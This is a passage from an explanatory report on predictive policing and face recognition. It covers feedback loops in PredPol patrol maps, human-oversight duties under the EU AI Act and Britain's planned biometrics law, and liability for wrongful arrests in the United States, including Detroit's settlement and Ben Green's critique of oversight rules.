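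The trial was also unsuitable for detecting a feedback loop, because incidents that officers discovered on a software day could enter the records the analyst consulted the next day. To compare the long-term effects, researchers would have to keep some districts on the software's map and others on the analyst's for months or years, then see how their records diverged.

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) measured one step of the loop in a large American city that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added home and commercial burglaries to the crimes used to generate the daily boxes. Officers received the new boxes, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw with similar ones they did not.

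| Incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average in PredPol boxes | Estimated effect of sending the box to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Calls about shots fired | 0.49 | +0.58 |
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.35 | −2.91 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.68 | +0.78 |

PredPol's data included calls about shots fired, so an increase in these calls would raise a box's score and bring more patrols. The fall in serious crime would have the opposite effect. Traffic incidents did not count towards the score, but they could have strengthened the feedback loop if the city had included them. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software uses.

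The estimates are uncertain. The effect on calls about shots fired is larger than the average number of calls, which is hard to take literally, and its margin of error almost includes zero. The fall in serious crime is only just statistically significant, and the rise in traffic incidents is not significant by the usual standard. The city did not track patrol cars, so Jabri had to assume that officers spent more time in the boxes they received. The study measured how patrols change the records, but not how the new incidents affect later maps.

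If patrols deter burglars, recorded crime falls, the box's score drops, and the software may send the patrols away. Burglars could then return. Akpinar and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake, which is the reverse of a runaway loop.

Jabri also found that the extra patrols widened the racial gap in arrests for serious violent crime in and around the boxes, as arrests of White people fell and arrests of Black people did not. This is compatible with the Los Angeles result because Jabri compared places on the officers' map with places off it, while Brantingham and colleagues compared two ways of choosing where to patrol. More patrols could widen the racial gap regardless of how the places are chosen.

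### Why the daily map looks right

A commander who checks the morning's map against recent incidents will usually find that they agree, because the map comes from those incidents. Officers' experience will often agree too, since they gained much of it in the same places. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, Isaac said that police basically use such software "to validate police decisions". A commander who practises selective adherence would make this worse by removing the few boxes that seemed surprising.

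The daily change is also too small to notice. If the urn contains 50 balls of each colour, one discovery in a neighbourhood raises its share of patrols from 50% to 50.5%, so no single map contains an obvious error that a commander could reject.

A commander cannot use incident counts to compare areas without also knowing how much time officers spent in each. Suppose officers discover 90 incidents during 900 hours of patrol in area A and 10 during 100 hours in area B. The map would show nine times as many incidents in A, even though officers found one for every ten hours of patrol in both areas.

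### How a police force could detect and break a loop

A force could begin by logging patrol hours and the reason for each visit, such as a call, the map or an officer's own decision. It should also record whether the public or a patrol reported each incident. An analyst could then compare how many incidents patrols discovered per hour and calculate what the map would look like without those incidents. Many forces lack such records, as the reporters who studied Plainfield's predictions found.

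Even good logs contain nothing about places that officers never visit. A force could send a small share of its patrols to places chosen at random, whatever their score. These patrols would find large errors much more easily than small ones. If officers discover incidents on 10% of visits to one area and 20% of visits to another, about 200 visits to each would usually be enough to detect the difference. For rates of 10% and 11%, the force would need nearly 15,000 visits to each. Random patrols also take officers away from places that may need them more, and mainly measure crimes that an officer can see.

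Victim surveys can find crimes that both patrols and emergency calls miss. But even Bogotá's large survey reached only about 500 people per district on average, far too few to rank individual streets. Akpinar and colleagues note that surveys usually record where victims live, while police need to know where the crime happened. A survey is therefore better for checking whether a whole district gets too few patrols than for correcting a daily map.

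An easier check is to look for places with unusual records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes software that groups similar areas and flags any whose reporting pattern differs from the others'. It does not estimate how much crime is missing, so someone still has to find out why a flagged area differs. Because the software measures similarity from the crime records, it may miss a bias that affects every area in a group.

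Before buying a system, a police force could simulate it under different assumptions about reporting, patrols and deterrence. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this and uses predictive policing as one of three case studies. The tool ranks the assumptions by how much they affect fairness over time, which could help the force decide what to measure first. For example, if the results depended mainly on how many incidents officers discover, logs of those discoveries would be more useful than another survey.

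Once a force has found a feedback loop, it could give less weight to incidents its officers discovered or leave out offences that police mostly find for themselves. It could also guarantee every area a minimum number of patrols. Relying more on the public's reports would weaken the loop, but it would favour places where people are willing to call the police. The force would still need surveys to find victims in places like Usaquén, where few crimes are reported to the police.

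## Legal duties of oversight and who answers for errors

No single officer makes the mistake in a feedback loop, since each day's map looks right. Yet most laws on police software focus on individual decisions and require that a person be able to check them. The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties of this kind, but police forces will not have to meet most of them until December 2027 at the earliest. Britain plans a new law on face recognition. In the United States, people mostly have to sue after something has gone wrong. Critics argue that oversight rules can do harm by making bad software seem safe and leaving the officer nearest to an error to take the blame.

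### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include face recognition and software that assesses a person's risk of offending. Article 14 requires the companies that supply these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of July 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

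- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of naming automation bias in the law. The supplier has to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but does not have to show that they catch errors. Awareness may not help much, since the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning had just been reminded of the other signs of a fire. A supplier might argue that a warning on the screen is enough, but a regulator could reply that Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective.

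The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes police face searches. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But this rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt its police, even though a mistaken identification can lead them to detain an innocent person.

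Article 26 covers organisations, such as police forces, that use high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to competent people, give them authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If a force has reason to think a system presents a serious risk, it must stop using it and inform the supplier and the regulator. Police must also record every retrospective face search in the case file and report each year on their use of these searches.

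A force generally needs approval from a judge or an independent authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, to search for a suspect's face in recorded footage. It does not need approval for an initial search to identify a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. This exception probably covers many searches like those that led to the wrongful arrests in Florida and New York, in which detectives had a picture but no name.

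The Act also bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a face match. The word "solely" weakens this protection, because police could still act on a false match by also citing a witness who mistook the same lookalike for the suspect.

### Predictions that remain lawful

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans, among other uses of AI, software that relies solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of police predicting terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban would probably also cover a system that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score.

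The ban still allows predictions about places, including burglary maps like those in Los Angeles. The guidelines also exclude gunshot sensors from it. If software uses a neighbourhood's score to assess someone who lives there, the ban may apply because the software is making a prediction about a person. Because the ban covers only AI systems, it would not stop an officer from treating frequent gunshot alerts as a reason to suspect a passer-by, as some officers did in Chicago.

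Police may also use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. For example, a judge can consult a risk score when deciding whether to detain someone accused of a serious offence. Under the guidelines, any factors added to a profile must be "real, substantial and meaningful", to prevent evasion. The guidelines also cite a 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, in which the EU's Court of Justice required a person to review every positive match using objective criteria.

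The ban concerns the risk that someone will commit a crime, so it may not cover a list like Chicago's, which predicted likely homicide victims. A European police force could argue that such a list was lawful, even if officers later searched it for suspects. A regulator could answer that searching the list for suspects is a banned prediction, since the ban covers the use of a system as well as its sale.

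The EU AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but their limits are largely untested. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator notes on its page *Prohibited practices*. About a year after the guidelines, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action over a banned practice.

### A deadline of 2027, or 2030

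The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes police tools. It attributes the delay partly to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements not being ready.

Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that buys a face search system in December 2026 could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before the Act's oversight duties apply. In the meantime, an EU directive on police data restricts police decisions made solely by automated means, but nearly all the decision aids in this field leave the final decision to a person.

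The 2026 law also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning. People who oversee high-risk systems will still have to be competent to do so, but only once the postponed duties apply.

### Britain's current rules and its planned law

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, as amended in 2025, also gives people extra protection when police use software to make a significant decision about them without "meaningful human involvement". They can normally challenge the decision and have a human reconsider it, with exceptions to protect investigations.

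Legal safeguards for automated decisions would rarely help someone arrested after a wrong face match, because a detective decided to make the arrest. To rely on them, the person would have to show that the detective's involvement was not meaningful. The person can instead sue for false imprisonment, and under the Police Act 1996 the chief constable is liable for unlawful acts that officers commit on duty.

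A court has already rejected human review as a sufficient safeguard against possible bias. In 2020, in a case brought by Cardiff resident Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. The police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. They pointed out that an officer reviewed each match, but the court replied that people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

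The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the planned law that the government announced on 4 November 2026. It proposes specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies that use face recognition and similar technologies. A new independent watchdog would take over the work of existing oversight bodies. The Home Office says the watchdog could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The government also promises a legal code of practice and independent tests for bias by age, sex and race.

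William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He also asked which safeguards Parliament would put in the law and which the government would leave to the code. Ministers could probably revise a code more easily than an act of Parliament, which would help them keep up with new technology but could also make safeguards easier to weaken.

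The government's announcement mainly covers the software and when police may use it. It does not specify what evidence a detective needs besides a match, although inspectors found that same month that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence. Removing bias from the algorithm would not correct that misunderstanding, but the code of practice could if it required investigators to record independent evidence before an arrest and the watchdog checked a sample of their files.

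### Suing the police in the United States

Someone wrongly arrested by American police can sue under Section 1983, a federal civil rights law that covers constitutional violations by state and local officials. The Fourth Amendment requires police to have probable cause for an arrest, which means enough evidence to reasonably believe that the person committed a crime. An arrest can therefore be lawful even if the person is innocent.

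If a judge approved an arrest warrant, the claimant usually has to show that the officer misled the judge or that no competent officer would have thought the evidence sufficient. An officer can mislead a judge by leaving out important facts, such as a large difference in height or the poor quality of the picture. The case file therefore needs to record what the officer knew when applying for the warrant.

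Officers can also claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. Showing this often requires an earlier court decision on similar facts. New technology makes this harder, because courts may not yet have ruled on an arrest that followed a face match. If a court grants immunity without deciding whether the arrest was lawful, the next claimant still has no precedent. Prosecutors have even stronger protection for their decisions to bring and continue a case.

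A US city cannot claim qualified immunity, but unlike a British chief constable, it is not automatically liable for its officers' mistakes. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. Seriously inadequate training can count as such a policy, but one detective's carelessness is usually not enough to make the city liable. The claimant may need to show a pattern of wrong matches, and many departments don't keep the records that would reveal one.

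### Detroit's settlement

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched his driving licence photo to an image from the shop's security camera. A security contractor who had watched the footage but had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photos. A ban on arrests based "solely" on a match might not have protected him, because the police could also have cited the contractor's identification.

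Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 and paid him $300,000. Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone based only on a face match, or only on a match followed by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime before they show a witness the photo. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

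These settlement terms are more useful to a detective than a general duty of oversight because they specify what must happen before an arrest. But they bind only Detroit, and the court's power to enforce them will end in 2028. The settlement also sets no precedent on immunity, so it does not make a lawsuit in another city much easier to win.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty of them restricted decisions made by software alone, 14 stressed that officials could use their own discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. His main objection to all three approaches is that people cannot reliably do what the rules require.

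An agency can avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving officials discretion to overrule the software often fails because people tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice. Policies that call for meaningful involvement usually require that officials be able to disagree with the software, understand it and consider other information. Green objects that most officials can already disagree, that explanations have not made people better at spotting errors, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the software's output.

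Green's second objection is that the rules make it easier to adopt bad software, because officials can answer complaints about errors or bias by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. He argues that if software is so unreliable that people must frequently overrule it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

He finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a risk score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be accurate and fair.

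Green would instead require agencies to justify in writing, before they use a system, why software belongs in the decision at all. He would rule out some uses, including police face recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the software is.

If people and software will work together, the agency would also need evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing the system with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use it, and monitoring it after it is introduced. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

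### Can an agency test its human check?

Removing the human would often be worse. Reviewers in Baltimore County rejected nearly all the objects flagged by the weapon detection software, and Allegheny County's hotline staff caught many scores that were too low. Green does not want to remove the human either. He acknowledges the Allegheny result but gives more weight to studies in which people did badly.

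That evidence comes largely from predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court. Green's argument is therefore weaker for alerts that someone can quickly check against the facts.

Better design may also improve oversight. Green mentions promising results from asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. He doubts that such measures can solve the whole problem, partly because even perfect oversight would not make an unjust use of software acceptable, an objection that no test of officers' accuracy can settle.

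Laws rarely specify how to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that is hard to check with traditional compliance tests. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but must watch people at work to learn whether they press it in time.

A police force could mix known AI errors into realistic cases and count how many its officers catch. If they caught 18 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Catching 90 of 100 would narrow the range to about 83% to 94%. The test must also include correct outputs, because an officer who rejects everything would catch every error. The force should set a pass mark in advance, based on the harm that each kind of mistake would cause.

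A test before deployment may understate how much officers will rely on the software, because they may be more careful when they know about the test and may come to depend on the software later. The force should therefore repeat the test after deployment, using unannounced cases.

Requiring public approval for surveillance tools does not guarantee that every tool gets reviewed. Seattle has a surveillance ordinance but reportedly never reviewed its emergency call software under it. A city therefore has to name someone to decide whether a new tool needs approval, and that person should not work for the department that wants the tool.

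### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame its operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which they had only limited control, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

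The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand partly fits this description. Other people had chosen the training and the classification rules, but soldiers had also broken launch procedures.

Green sees the same pattern in Detroit. After Robert Williams's arrest became public, representatives of the three companies behind the face recognition system blamed how police had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to introduce a system known to perform poorly on Black faces in a city with a large Black population.

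The detective had more control than a Patriot crew because he had months to find independent evidence and could have declined to seek a warrant. Elish's concept fits best when the operator lacked the information, time or authority to prevent the error. An officer who had all three and ignored an alibi deserves some of the blame, even if the software was bad.

A high error rate increases the responsibility of everyone who knows about it. If only one match in 25 is right, a detective should expect each new match to be wrong. A chief who supplies such matches should expect some detectives to forget this, and can require independent evidence before an arrest.

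### Operator, commander, agency and vendor

Several people and organizations can share the blame for an error. In the same case, a detective can be careless, a commander can fail to ask questions, a police force can neglect training and a vendor can hide a fault. Each should answer for the decisions they controlled, and an investigator needs different records to judge each of them.

| Who | What they should answer for | Records an investigator needs |
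|---|---|---|
| Operator | Checking the output with the time and information available | What the screen displayed, what the operator checked, and why they accepted or rejected the output |
| Commander | Acting on the result and asking where it came from | The decision, the reasons for it and the source of each important claim |
| Agency | Choosing and testing the system, training staff and giving them enough time | Test results, the contract, training attendance, workload and known errors |
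| Vendor | The design, accuracy claims and known faults | Software versions, settings, error rates by group and reports of faults |

For example, software might match a blurred image to an innocent man, and a detective might arrest him without checking his alibi. The detective has to explain why nobody checked the alibi if the file shows that he or she knew about it. A commander who ordered the arrest within the hour should answer for the rush. Training records might show that the force never taught detectives that a match is only a lead. The vendor's tests might show that the software performed badly on blurred images, and the company might not have told the police.

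The AI Act divides some duties in a similar way. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists suppliers' duties, such as retaining the logs they control, having each system assessed before sale, registering it and correcting faults. Organisations that use a system have their own duties but may not realise it. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a compliance adviser describes organisations that wrongly treat evidence about a system as "the vendor's job".

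A contract can prevent access to important records. Omnilert declined to release the image that led police to Taki Allen in Baltimore County, and Seattle's ambulance contractor holds the data on callers whom dispatchers transfer to its nurse line. An agency should therefore secure access to such records for itself and outside investigators before it signs a contract.

According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 12 Logging Recordkeeping Deployer Obligations*, the AI Act requires logs of biometric identification to record when someone used the system, which database they searched, the image that produced the result and who verified it. These details could show whether two people checked a match, but the officer's own notes would still be necessary to show whether anyone looked into an alibi.

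The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. The killings in Castellón came seven months after the judge relied on a low risk score, and Robert Williams was arrested more than a year after the theft. A police force should keep the logs at least until the criminal case is over and the time limit for a lawsuit has passed.

People who don't know that software played a part cannot ask for those records. The AI Act generally requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, but separate rules apply to the police, who can delay or withhold information to protect an investigation. Secrecy may be necessary before an arrest, but once police have charged someone, the defence should receive the match, the image and the list of other candidates, because one of those candidates may be the culprit.
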